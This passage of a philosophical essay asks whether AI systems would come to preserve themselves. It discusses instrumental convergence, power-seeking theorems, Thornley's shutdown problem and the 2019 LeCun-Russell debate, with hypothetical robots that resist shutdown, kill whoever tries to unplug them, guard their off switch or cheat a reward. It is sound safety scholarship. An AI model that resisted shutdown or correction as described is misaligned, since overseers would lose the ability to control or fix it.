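Dried yeast complicates such a sharp distinction. It can sit in a cupboard for a year with its metabolism almost stopped, much as the coffee robot can sit there switched off, and then revive in warm water. Nave could reply that the yeast is slowly deteriorating, but so is the robot, as its battery ages and its tyres perish. The remaining difference is that the yeast repairs itself when it revives, while the robot needs a technician.

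Nave wants closure to explain a kind of error, as well as to distinguish living things from machines. In the interview with Brain Inspired, she says she has long looked for a kind of error that is relative to the individual but not a matter of opinion. A thermostat setting of 30°C is a mistake only from the point of view of the people in the room. But someone who thinks they can live without food is wrong by a standard that comes from their own body, whatever they or anyone else may want. This is an advantage of her account, since neither a designer nor an observer has to supply the standard.

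The thesis goes further and concludes that only systems with closure of constraints have their own existence as the goal of their operations. It describes them as intrinsically active in seeking out energy. That does not follow from the definition of closure, which requires only that the parts renew one another. A cell floating in nutrients could meet this condition and still do nothing when the nutrients ran out. It would have a need and a standard of failure, but it would not act to meet the need. To conclude that a system with survival at stake also acts to protect itself, one has to add something like Di Paolo's adaptivity.

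The philosopher Matteo Colombo reviewed the book favourably in *Kathryn Nave's A Drive to Survive* (2025). In the passage that Nave shared from the review, he calls the book "a welcome intervention in this debate" and praises it as accessible to readers in both philosophy and science. Colombo already had doubts about the free energy principle. In *First principles in the life sciences*, he and Wright observe that people have called it a postulate, a natural law and an imperative, and they find its status and scope unclear. His praise is therefore stronger support for Nave's criticism of Friston than for closure of constraints.

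The philosopher Justin Garson has proposed a family of counterexamples to closure. *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* (2024) replies that every theoretical model idealises, and that biologists should judge this one by how well it guides experiments. That is a fair defence of closure as a research tool, but it is less help in deciding whether survival really matters only to self-producing things, because a useful model can still be wrong about that.

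### What follows for prediction and for evolution

If the position is right, prediction is not enough to put a system's survival at stake, because the grid's control centre predicts better than any bacterium and its survival is not at stake.

This view also doesn't require a history of natural selection. *Biological Organization*, an introduction to the approach, explains why living things have purposes mainly by how they work now, rather than by how they evolved. Suppose some molecules came together by chance into an exact copy of a living bacterium. The copy would have no ancestors, but it would die without food like any other bacterium, so on this view its survival would be at stake from the start. Natural selection is still the best explanation of why ordinary bacteria are so good at finding food, since needing food doesn't guarantee being able to find it.

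Self-preservation in the strict sense is a matter of behaviour, and a machine can behave that way with nothing at stake. Kiverstein and colleagues describe a simulation in which an artificial bacterium learned to steer towards food by minimising expected free energy, although the program had no metabolism and could not starve. The coffee robot that avoids an open stairwell also has nothing at stake. Nave can accept both cases and say that nothing matters to the program or the robot, but then her account does not predict which machines will resist being switched off.

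### Software that dies with its hardware

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, also thinks that today's AI systems lack real motivation because they are not alive, but still accepts the free energy principle. Kiefer argues that real motivation depends on how a system's thinking relates to its hardware.

The argument draws on the idea of mortal computation, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton popularised. Ordinary software is "immortal" in the sense that another machine can run an exact copy after the first one breaks. This works because engineers design digital chips so that small physical differences don't change the result. For example, a circuit still reads a voltage as a 1 if it wobbles slightly around the right level. In mortal computation, a system learns to use the quirks of one piece of hardware, so what it has learned is useless anywhere else. If the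 coffee robot worked like this, the technician could not have copied it into a new frame, and the pattern would have been lost with the body.

Kiefer adds the stronger condition that physical fluctuations in the hardware must themselves be changes in what the system believes and wants. In a digital computer, a large enough fluctuation flips a bit and may crash the program. Kiefer argues that in a brain, small fluctuations can affect what the whole animal does. This gives animals a source of action that no one has written down as a rule and lets them change their own aims, as people do when they change their habits. A digital agent can learn to cheat its reward function, for example by switching off its camera so that it sees no mess to clean up, but it has no motive to change the basic program that determines what it does with a reward.

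This also bears on attempts to give machines a survival drive by programming them to keep certain variables within limits. Kiefer grants that such a program could lead a system to "want" to avoid its own destruction, but puts the word in quotation marks because the rule would still be a fixed part of a simulation. If a digital agent and an analogue one made the same choices, with the same mixture of planning and chance, it is not obvious why only the analogue one, whose randomness comes from thermal noise, should count as wanting something. Kiefer's answer is largely that desire just is a tendency to act that comes from within, and that a simulated agent's movements come from its code. Someone who thinks the code is part of the agent will not accept this.

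Kiefer denies that an agent that cannot be copied must cling to life. In Kiefer's theory, being an agent does not fundamentally mean preserving oneself no matter what, if "oneself" means something as narrow as this particular body. Living things maintain their form, but according to the theory they also tend towards variety and change, and this second tendency is more basic. Maintaining local structure regardless of the consequences is characteristic of cancer. Organisms avoid death because their bodies are disposed to stay in certain states, and Kiefer regards their attachment to any particular form as contingent. So even if only mortal hardware can support real motivation, it does not follow that everything with such hardware will put its own survival first.

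The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a related view about consciousness, known as biological naturalism. Like Hohwy, he thinks that brains work by prediction, but he holds that their most basic predictions concern the state of the body, such as its temperature and blood chemistry, and serve to keep it alive. This regulation extends to single cells, which must constantly renew themselves, and he doubts that one can separate what a brain does from the living material that does it. Seth therefore thinks it unlikely that a digital computer could be conscious, however intelligent it became. His argument concerns whether a machine could mind dying, and leaves open whether an unconscious machine might act to stay switched on.

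### A robot that has to look after itself

A natural reply is that someone could build a robot that depends on its own upkeep. Recharging is not enough, as the solar-powered robot shows. But suppose the coffee robot's battery is ruined if it ever runs flat, its joints seize up without daily oil, and it has to make its own spare parts, including parts for the machine that makes them. Its structure would then depend on its activity, and if every part helped to renew another, it would meet the definition of closure, which doesn't require carbon or water.

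Nave's main answer is that building a self-producing robot is almost impossible. An engineer can make the parts of a machine one at a time and store them. Each part of an organism falls apart unless the others are already working, so they all have to be present and coordinated from the start. She thinks the only way to get an organism is to start with a primitive cell and wait billions of years. The difficulty is real, but it may be smaller than she thinks. Builders support the stones of an arch with a wooden frame until the last one is in place, and an engineer might likewise keep each perishable part going from outside until the robot could take over. Nave describes her case against machines as conceptual analysis, which needs no experiment to confirm it, but whether a robot could ever do without that outside support is an engineering question.

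Kiefer is less pessimistic and thinks people could make artificial life by shaping processes already under way. Researchers have built small artificial organisms called xenobots out of living cells, and some new computers use the noise in their own hardware to represent probabilities. Kiefer advises great caution about going further.

Kiverstein and colleagues take up Di Paolo's suggestion for getting round this problem. Nobody has built a robot with a metabolism, but researchers can try to build one whose habits sustain themselves. Such a habit lasts only as long as the robot keeps acting on it, so it can be precarious even though the robot's metal frame is not. But the robot then has a way of behaving at stake rather than its body, and it might keep up the habit even if doing so wore out its wheels.

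## The view that almost any goal gives a reason to survive

The coffee robot has nothing at stake in Nave's sense, but it still has a reason to stay off the stairs. The best-known statement of that reason is from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2019, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Stephen Omohundro, also a computer scientist, had argued the point in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it part of a broader thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Bostrom's list of these means includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

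### Survival as a means

A chess robot can't play chess after someone turns it off. If its goal is to play good chess, then it should try to stay on, as Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) uses the same reasoning to question roboticists' common reassurance that they can always unplug the machine. If the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, its best plan may be to kill the roboticist, because a goal that mentions only chess gives no weight to human life.

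Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the conditions more carefully. An agent has a reason to try to survive if its goal extends some way into the future and it could act later to make success more likely. People usually also value survival for its own sake, but designers can build an artificial agent that doesn't. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. His example is filing tax returns, which people with all sorts of goals have reason to do but which nobody would call a drive.

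How much survival is worth to such an agent depends on what would happen if it didn't survive. Suppose the coffee robot delivers 20 cups a day and the office will stay open for another 100 days. If the robot falls down the stairs and nobody replaces it, 2,000 cups go undelivered. If an identical robot arrives two days later, the loss is only 40 cups. If the robot that arrives two days later can deliver 25 cups a day, it will deliver 2,450 cups in the remaining 98 days, so the old robot serves its goal best by letting the technician scrap it. A robot with a survival drive would have a reason to avoid destruction in all three cases. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The replacement robot illustrates one reason he needs it, since staying on promotes coffee delivery only by comparison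 with some alternative.

Bostrom accepts that a successor with the same goal can do as well as the original agent. For software that can copy itself, he thinks the survival of one particular body matters less than the survival of something with that goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve even its goals. But a robot that wants coffee delivered can foresee that less will be delivered if it switches to tea. That seems a good enough reason to avoid the switch if it can, even though after the switch it would no longer fail by its own standard when it delivered no coffee.

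An agent also won't necessarily do something just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The same applies to survival. The coffee robot will make a short detour around an open stairwell, but whether it would injure a technician to stay switched on depends on what else it values.

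### Counting the places an agent could end up

Saying that "almost any" goal favours survival requires a way of counting goals, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) supplied in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked whether people worry about power-seeking machines only because they imagine machines as human. The same question came up when Russell debated the AI researcher Yann LeCun in 2019.

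Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Each state has a reward, discounted by $\gamma$ as in Altman's sums. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Shutdown is an absorbing state, one that the agent can never leave.

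Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to a junction, from which it can enter any of three rooms and then stay there for ever. Each state's reward comes independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent doesn't discount, so only its long-run average reward matters, and the single step at the junction makes no difference. It therefore heads for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states (shutdown and the three rooms) is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the best one is a room is 3/4. With $n$ rooms it is $n/(n+1)$, which is 90 per cent for nine rooms and 99 per cent for ninety-nine. These agents usually avoid shutdown because it is only one of the places they could end up, and usually not the best, even though they place no special value on staying on.

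Discounting weakens the effect. Let the rewards be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and call the reward at shutdown $r_S$, the reward at the junction $r_J$, and the highest of the three room rewards $M$. Measured per step, shutting down is worth $r_S$ and going on is worth $(1-\gamma)r_J + \gamma M$. The chance that $r_S$ falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number itself, so the probability that the agent goes on is the average value of going on. The average of $r_J$ is 1/2, and the average of the highest of three draws is 3/4, which gives

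$$P(\text{goes on}) = (1-\gamma)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \gamma\cdot\frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{4}.$$

An agent that cares only about the next step ($\gamma = 0$) is as likely to shut down as to keep running. The probability that it keeps running is 72.5 per cent at $\gamma = 0.9$ and approaches 75 per cent as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues prove their theorem without assuming a particular distribution. They take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Of the 24 ways to arrange rewards of 10, 7, 3 and 1 among the four end states, six put the 10 on shutdown and eighteen put it in one of the rooms. "Most" reward functions favour going on in the sense that, for any starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour going on as favour shutting down.

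Turner and colleagues prove that, in this sense, agents that maximise average reward tend not to stay forever in any one state if they could stay in another instead. An agent may still pass through a state where it could have stayed, as a robot may pause in the middle of a room. But it can't leave shutdown once it enters, so to end up in any other state it has to avoid shutdown altogether. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but ignoring the usual score. If moving left means death by ghost and moving right leaves thousands of long-run possibilities open, then most reward functions favour moving right, although few of them resemble the real score.

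The proof covers optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Real agents are rarely optimal and usually can't observe everything. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two attempts to go further. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to a broad class of decision rules that can be redirected from one goal to another. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that has learned a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* also warns against inferring how trained agents will behave from the behavior of optimal ones.

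A more basic problem is that the result depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and from which it can never return. If the small case has nine dream states instead of one shutdown state, the best end state lies in Dreamland with probability 9/12, so most agents choose to go there. If this prediction is right, engineers can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But the prediction may be wrong, because a clever agent would realise that counting one sheep is much like counting another. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would do, in the original case as well as in Dreamland.

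The second answer is more plausible. Outcomes should count as different only when they differ in how well they serve the agent's goal. To a robot that cares about coffee, a thousand ways of being off are much the same, while the things it could do if it stayed on would deliver very different amounts of coffee. The conclusion therefore still holds for the coffee robot, but only because of the content of its goal, which the counting was supposed to make it unnecessary to consider.

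Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's rewards tells us little about the actual agent. If an agent's reward is highest at shutdown, it will shut down, whatever it would have done under the eighteen other arrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards rather than random ones, but they add that it may be hard to find rewards that give no incentive to seek power in harmful ways.

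### What agents with random goals would do

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, takes the idea of a random goal literally and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each complete way the world might go a random score for how well it satisfies her desires. He assumes that every world has the same expected score, that a score is as likely to lie a given distance above that average as below it, and that one world's score carries no information about another's. On these assumptions, in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one protects her life and the other ends it.

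This is consistent with the figure of 3/4. The agent in the small case has four plans: to shut down, or to go to the junction and enter one of the three rooms. Shutdown has an even chance of being better than any one of the other plans, but it has to be better than all three to be the best. Gallow accepts this and concludes that in a sequence of decisions, Sia's choices will be biased towards acts that allow more choices later.

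But he denies that this is a bias towards survival, and gives Russian roulette as a counterexample. Suppose Sia can play up to nine rounds. In each, she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. She has ten plans, since she can stop before any of the nine rounds or play them all, and only one plan avoids the gun entirely. If she is equally likely to adopt any of them, she has a 90 per cent chance of playing at least one round, even though attempting all nine would give her only about a 19 per cent chance of surviving. The example works, but it is unusual because the safe option ends her choices and the dangerous one prolongs them. In ordinary life death ends them, so Gallow's bias would normally favour staying alive.

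Gallow also finds a bias that might favour death. If the scores follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of a guaranteed outcome varies as much as a single score, but a fifty-fifty gamble averages two independent scores, so its value varies only about 71 per cent as much. When there are three or more options, the one whose value varies most is the most likely to come top. Gallow points out that if Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

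The even odds in one-off choices depend on assuming that a desire for something is as likely as a desire for its opposite. If goals were assigned at random, half of all coffee robots would want the coffee not to arrive, and such a robot could get what it wants by being destroyed, as long as no one else delivered the coffee. Nobody would build a robot with that goal, because people build machines to do work, and a machine usually has to keep running to do it. The case for survival is therefore stronger for the goals that people actually choose. But this argument no longer covers almost all possible goals, and designers may also choose goals that make a machine easy to turn off.

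Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more support for survival. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, expects its utilities to stay the same, and faces a finite tree of choices and chance events leading to at least three possible outcomes. The agent's utilities are random in a looser sense than Gallow's. No outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the chance that the agent values every outcome equally is zero. Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

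He then compares the lotteries, or probabilities over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If an agent dies, it can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery is possible. A living agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, and it could usually produce others. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set of lotteries. If the living agent can also shift the probabilities in every direction, it will almost certainly choose survival, and it will accept some small sacrifice or risk to get it.

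Suppose that if the coffee robot is off, there is a 30 per cent chance that a colleague delivers the coffee, a 10 per cent chance that the colleague spills it on the way, and a 60 per cent chance that nobody brings any. If the robot stays on, it can raise or lower each of these probabilities. A robot that wants coffee delivered can deliver it, one that wants it spilled can spill it, and one that wants no coffee in the building can hide the cups. Each does better by staying on, so even the robot that wants no coffee has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it from working.

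Tarsney admits that it is somewhat idealised to assume that a living agent could get the dead agent's lottery by doing nothing. The assumption fails if the agent dislikes existing, or if its presence changes how other people behave. Survival also usually involves a trade-off, in which the agent gives up one kind of control to get another. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict which option a random agent will choose.

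His proof uses a choice between two kinds of power. With four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first option, which gives it a utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that only wants one outcome should take the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Whether an agent will risk its survival for some other advantage can likewise depend on what it wants. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal.

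### Preferences about an off switch

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about what an agent with fairly ordinary preferences, rather than random goals, would do about a button that shuts it down.

In the first, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. These acts affect only the probability of a press. Thornley assumes that the agent:

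- ranks any two lotteries the same way whatever else is on offer;
- looks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next;
- does not care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button;
- does not care how probability is divided between things to which it is indifferent;
- has transitive preferences, so that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
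- prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

Such an agent will try to prevent a press of the shutdown button if it prefers the result of staying on, and will try to cause one if it prefers the result of shutting down. For instance, if interfering would cut the chance of a press from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, an agent that prefers the result of staying on will interfere.

The second theorem implies that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often care whether someone presses the button. It applies to agents whose preferences are transitive, complete, and independent of what other options are available. Complete means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short life or a long one, discover between zero and five facts in either, and it prefers more facts to fewer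 in lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with four facts and a long life with four, it must prefer a long life with five to a short life with four. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 ways of pairing a short life with a long one.

The third theorem concerns the hope that an agent won't interfere because it would have to give up too much. It keeps the assumptions of the second and adds two more. The agent must be indifferent between histories that match in how well it does at each step and in when shutdown comes, and it must be patient enough, in at least one case, to give up something now for a greater gain later. Suppose the coffee robot would rather deliver four cups today and seven tomorrow than five on each day, and would rather deliver five on each day than deliver five today and then shut down. By transitivity, it prefers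 four cups and then seven to five cups and then shutdown, so it will sacrifice a cup today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. A more patient agent will sacrifice more.

These theorems apply equally to agents that want to be shut down. They show how hard it is to make an agent neutral about the shutdown button, but they don't establish that it would rather stay on. That conclusion still requires Omohundro's and Bostrom's premise that the agent can do more for its goal if it keeps running.

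### Goals that give no reason to survive

Some goals require the agent's destruction. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft flew into an asteroid to change its orbit, and it would have failed if it had survived. Gallow gives a more extreme example, an agent whose only goal is to kill itself. A defender of the convergence argument can reply that most such agents still have to survive until the right moment. A spacecraft that has to hit an asteroid, for example, has good reason to avoid other rocks on the way. This is a good reply for long missions, but it gives the spacecraft no reason to survive after the impact, and it gives an agent that can achieve its goal by shutting down immediately no reason to survive at all.

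Bostrom argues that even a task with a definite end, such as making 32 paperclips, could give an agent a reason to survive, because the agent could never be quite certain that it had finished. It might count the paperclips again, and then check the count, for as long as it had nothing better to do. But it would eventually stop if checking had even a small drawback. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure of success and each check recovers half of the remaining expected loss. The first check is worth 0.5 per cent of the value of the task, the second 0.25 per cent, the third 0.125 per cent and the fourth about 0.06 per cent. If the drawback of each check is equivalent to losing 0.1 per cent of the task's value, the agent stops after three and has no further reason to survive.

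A very short horizon also removes the reason to survive. In the three-room case, an agent that looked only one step ahead was as likely to shut down as not. Thornley replies that an agent with no patience at all would be of little use, because each step lasts only as long as one action and the agent would seem to us to be flailing wildly. He is surely right about that extreme, but a robot needs only enough patience to finish its task. A robot that cared only about its current delivery would avoid the stairs on its way to the customer, and it would have no reason to resist a technician who switched it off afterwards. Whether that is patient enough depends on the job, since a robot like this could fetch coffee but couldn't run the café.

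The remaining case is an agent that doesn't care whether it keeps running. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed correcting an agent's utility so that a press of the button is always exactly as good as no press. If the robot expects to deliver 50 more cups, for example, a press would earn it a credit worth 50 cups. The credit can apply only to the button, so the robot would still avoid the stairs. Such an agent escapes Thornley's theorems because its preferences depend on which options are available. Thornley thinks the idea shows some promise but notes that earlier work found several ways such agents can still fail to shut down safely. One worry is that an agent that gains nothing either way has no reason to keep the button working.

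Thornley is exploring a different solution, training agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent would prefer more facts to fewer when comparing lives of the same length, but would have no preference between short lives and long ones. For example, it might have no preference between a short life with four facts and a long life with four, and still have none if the long life had five. If engineers can train a capable agent to have such preferences, it could pursue its goals competently without having a reason to resist shutdown.

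### What the argument requires

Whether an agent with a goal protects itself depends on what it knows and what it can do. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays board games and video games, learns a model of each game and uses that model to plan its moves, so within the game it is a predictive agent with a goal. But as Thornley observes, it presumably doesn't know that people can shut it down, and it couldn't stop them if it did. It therefore does nothing to prevent shutdown, even though it would win no more games afterwards.

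An agent has an instrumental reason to survive only if it has a goal that its future actions could advance. To act on that reason, it must also be able to foresee a threat and have some influence over whether the threat succeeds. Prediction provides only the foresight. The argument doesn't require ancestors, a self-producing body or a survival drive, so it can apply to software whose only reason to survive is the work it has left to do.

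## The view that the urge to survive is a product of natural selection

A bacterium swims away from poison because ancestors that did so left more descendants. It has no plans that death would interrupt. Some scientists think the urge to survive comes only from this kind of evolutionary history. If they are right, a machine without such a history would have no wish to live, however intelligent it was.

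The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and point out that the goal has to come from something other than intelligence. In animals it came from natural selection, which built instincts for survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems. Zador and LeCun argue that because AI systems never went through natural selection, they had no need of a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

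Zador and LeCun support this by comparing species. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely and have no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans are also clever, but they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, likewise argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thinks human reasoning is accompanied by a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources only because natural selection is competitive. He has also joked that women are an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer.

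These examples show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but orangutans and female elephants still avoid danger as much as other animals do. The philosopher Maarten Boudry repeats Pinker's joke in a 2026 essay for Human Progress, and concedes in a footnote that women have a strong instinct for self-preservation too. The bacterium is better evidence because it shows that self-preservation doesn't require intelligence. But showing that intelligence can exist without self-preservation would require an example of something intelligent that makes no effort to survive, and natural selection has shaped every intelligent animal.

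### A cortex with no wish to live

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later turned to brain research, describes the neocortex in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He says this folded outer sheet of the human brain learns a model of the world and uses it to predict what the senses will report next. He compares the model to a map, which can show a traveller how to reach a town but has no goals of its own.

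On his account, motives come from older parts of the brain. He imagines a conversation in which these parts say they are hungry, and the cortex replies that there is food in two places, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The cortex mentions the tigers calmly, but the older parts are alarmed and reject crossing the field.

Hawkins applied this view to machines in a 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Jeff Hawkins*. He argued that an artificial cortex might understand the world deeply without concluding that it should care about living. People don't learn to want to live either, he said, because their DNA builds the desire in. Fridman suggested that a sense of its own mortality might help a system achieve its goals. Hawkins replied that a cortex might need some motivation to be useful but would not produce any on its own.

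If Hawkins is right, the neocortex, the best predictor we know of, has no drive to survive. That is a serious problem for the view that prediction alone leads to self-preservation. His argument depends only on the difference between predicting an outcome and preferring it. That difference doesn't depend on which part of the brain is older, so the argument can hold even if his account of the brain's anatomy is wrong. That account is open to dispute, since birds and reptiles have tissue related to the neocortex, and the cortex constantly exchanges signals with deeper structures.

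However, an isolated cortex, like a weather-forecasting program, is not a predictive agent unless it is connected to something that acts. Hawkins accepts this, and says an intelligent machine will also need a physical or virtual body and some idea of what is dangerous. Suppose an engineer puts an artificial cortex into the coffee robot and adds a simple controller that approves any plan the cortex predicts will end with coffee delivered. The cortex predicts that the route past the open stairwell will probably end with a broken robot and no coffee, so the controller rejects it. The robot avoids the stairs even though neither part has an urge to survive.

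The writer Calum Chace makes much the same objection in a review of the book, but he goes too far by extending it to any machine with goals.

Hawkins says he is confident because he understands the mechanism he wants to build. He thinks a self-driving car will not one day announce that it is tired of driving, just as a computer cannot decide to add another register (a small store for data) to its processor. The comparison doesn't quite work, because a computer would have to change its design to gain a register, but the robot's existing design makes it avoid the stairs.

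### Whether only selection could do it

Natural selection explains very well why animals protect themselves. But concluding that machines won't do so because they didn't evolve requires a further premise, that nothing else could produce the same behaviour. This premise is easy to overlook, and the corresponding claim about other traits is often false. Zador and LeCun mention flight as an example of a useful adaptation. Selection produced flight in insects, birds and bats, but aeroplanes, which did not evolve, also fly.

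Zador and LeCun do not defend the premise. They say machines did not *need* to evolve a survival instinct, which leaves open whether machines might get one another way. Hawkins rejects the premise as stated because he thinks engineers could deliberately give a machine a desire to live.

Boudry comes closest to holding that the urge to survive is a product of natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he recalls that he had always assumed natural selection was the only, or at least the most plausible, way to produce selfishness. His 2026 essay, *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, defends this view by attacking its main rival, instrumental convergence.

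Boudry argues that a chess program has a goal only in a much thinner sense than an evolved animal does. An evolved animal pursues its goals persistently and in all kinds of situations, and it resists attempts to change them. A chess program tries to win the current game, but none has ever resisted being switched off just before checkmate. Boudry infers that we see our own kind of goal in machines because, until recently, the only agents we knew were products of evolution.

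The chess program is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Like MuZero, it has no information about off switches and no way to affect them, so it would do nothing about them even if its desire to win were as persistent as any animal's desires.

Boudry also makes a proposal about design. Engineers should give machines goals that apply only while the machine is running and are always subject to further instructions. They might add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the machine's reward to zero. Suppose that the coffee robot has delivered 5 cups today and expects to deliver 20 more when a technician comes to switch it off. If it obeys, it keeps its score of 5. If it resists, it scores 0 if the rule catches it and 25 if not. With a probability $d$ of being caught, resisting is the better choice when

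$$25(1-d) > 5,$$

that is, when $d$ is below 80 per cent. If the technician comes first thing in the morning, the robot has delivered nothing and scores 0 by obeying, so even certain detection gives it no reason to obey. The other part of the proposal has a similar gap. A robot that counts only the cups it delivers while running can still raise its total by running for longer. To remove that incentive, its designers would have to make it indifferent to how long it runs, which is what Armstrong's correction attempts.

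Better rules may be possible, but if a machine needs a special rule to stop it from resisting shutdown, something other than natural selection has given it a reason to resist. Boudry's case is stronger for a survival drive in the strict sense, where an agent values its own continuation for its own sake. Instrumental convergence does not explain such a motive, which plausibly arises only where selection or a designer has put it there. The difference between the two kinds of motive may matter little to someone trying to switch off a robot, since either could lead it to resist.

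### The exchange of 2019

When LeCun posted the *Scientific American* article on Facebook, Stuart Russell and others replied, and by 10 October The Next Web (2019) was reporting on their debate about instrumental convergence. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Russell described a decision problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human first. Suppose that the human has a 1 per cent chance of intervening and that pressing the button carries no penalty. The robot delivers the coffee with probability 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and with probability 1 if it presses the button, so pressing the button is the best policy. Russell stressed that he had not given the robot a survival instinct, hatred or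 a desire for power.

LeCun replied that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He argued that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that designers can add terms to the objective when something goes wrong. He also said that even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as people are vulnerable to viruses, and that a second machine built specifically to stop the first would win if the two had similar computing power.

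Most of these are reasons to think that people could keep such a robot under control. They don't show that it would lack a reason to protect itself, and the remark about the delivered coffee implies that it has one until it delivers the coffee. Zador's main reply doesn't show that it would lack one either. He argued that killing people would be risky for the robot, and that a robot powerful enough to get away with it would have many other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he wanted to avoid that too, and a robot that guards its off switch is already preserving itself.

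LeCun argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, because otherwise solitary animals like orangutans would also seek dominance. But an orangutan living alone in a forest has little to gain from dominating others, so its behaviour is a poor test of how strongly an agent pursues something that would help it.

His argument about safeguards was stronger. In Russell's example, the robot will leave the human alone if the penalty for pressing the button is greater than the value of a hundredth of a cup of coffee. But this penalty applies only to the button. If the robot can lock the kitchen door instead, the designers have to anticipate that and penalize it in advance too.

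Russell and LeCun disagreed about how well people choose a system's objective. Russell cited Facebook, which built its platform to maximise clicks and later had to stop. He took this as proof that clever people give powerful systems the wrong objective. LeCun thought it unremarkable because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them, as societies do with laws.

Several participants in the debate made concessions. LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard, that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective, and that people must therefore be able to update it. Zador agreed that giving machines the right values is an important and unsolved problem. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who tried to mediate, accepted LeCun's point that people can control machines' objectives far more directly than other people's, but thought that future systems might be able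 to defeat attempts to do so. Russell conceded the least, though he had never claimed that machines would have a built-in survival instinct.

According to LeCun, the participants still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective was bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was not. The word "somehow" leaves out an important part of the dispute, which is that a robot that wants to deliver coffee has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to tea. By the end, nobody in the thread was defending the claim that self-preservation can come only from evolution.

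### Whether AI systems are evolving

Even if only natural selection could produce an urge to survive, machines might still acquire one by evolving. Hawkins sees this danger. He told Fridman that evolution requires self-replication, and that people should never build a self-replicating machine. He also doubted that, within a hundred years, anyone would build a factory that could mine its own materials and make new factories. But software can reproduce without a factory by copying itself to existing computers, as computer viruses do.

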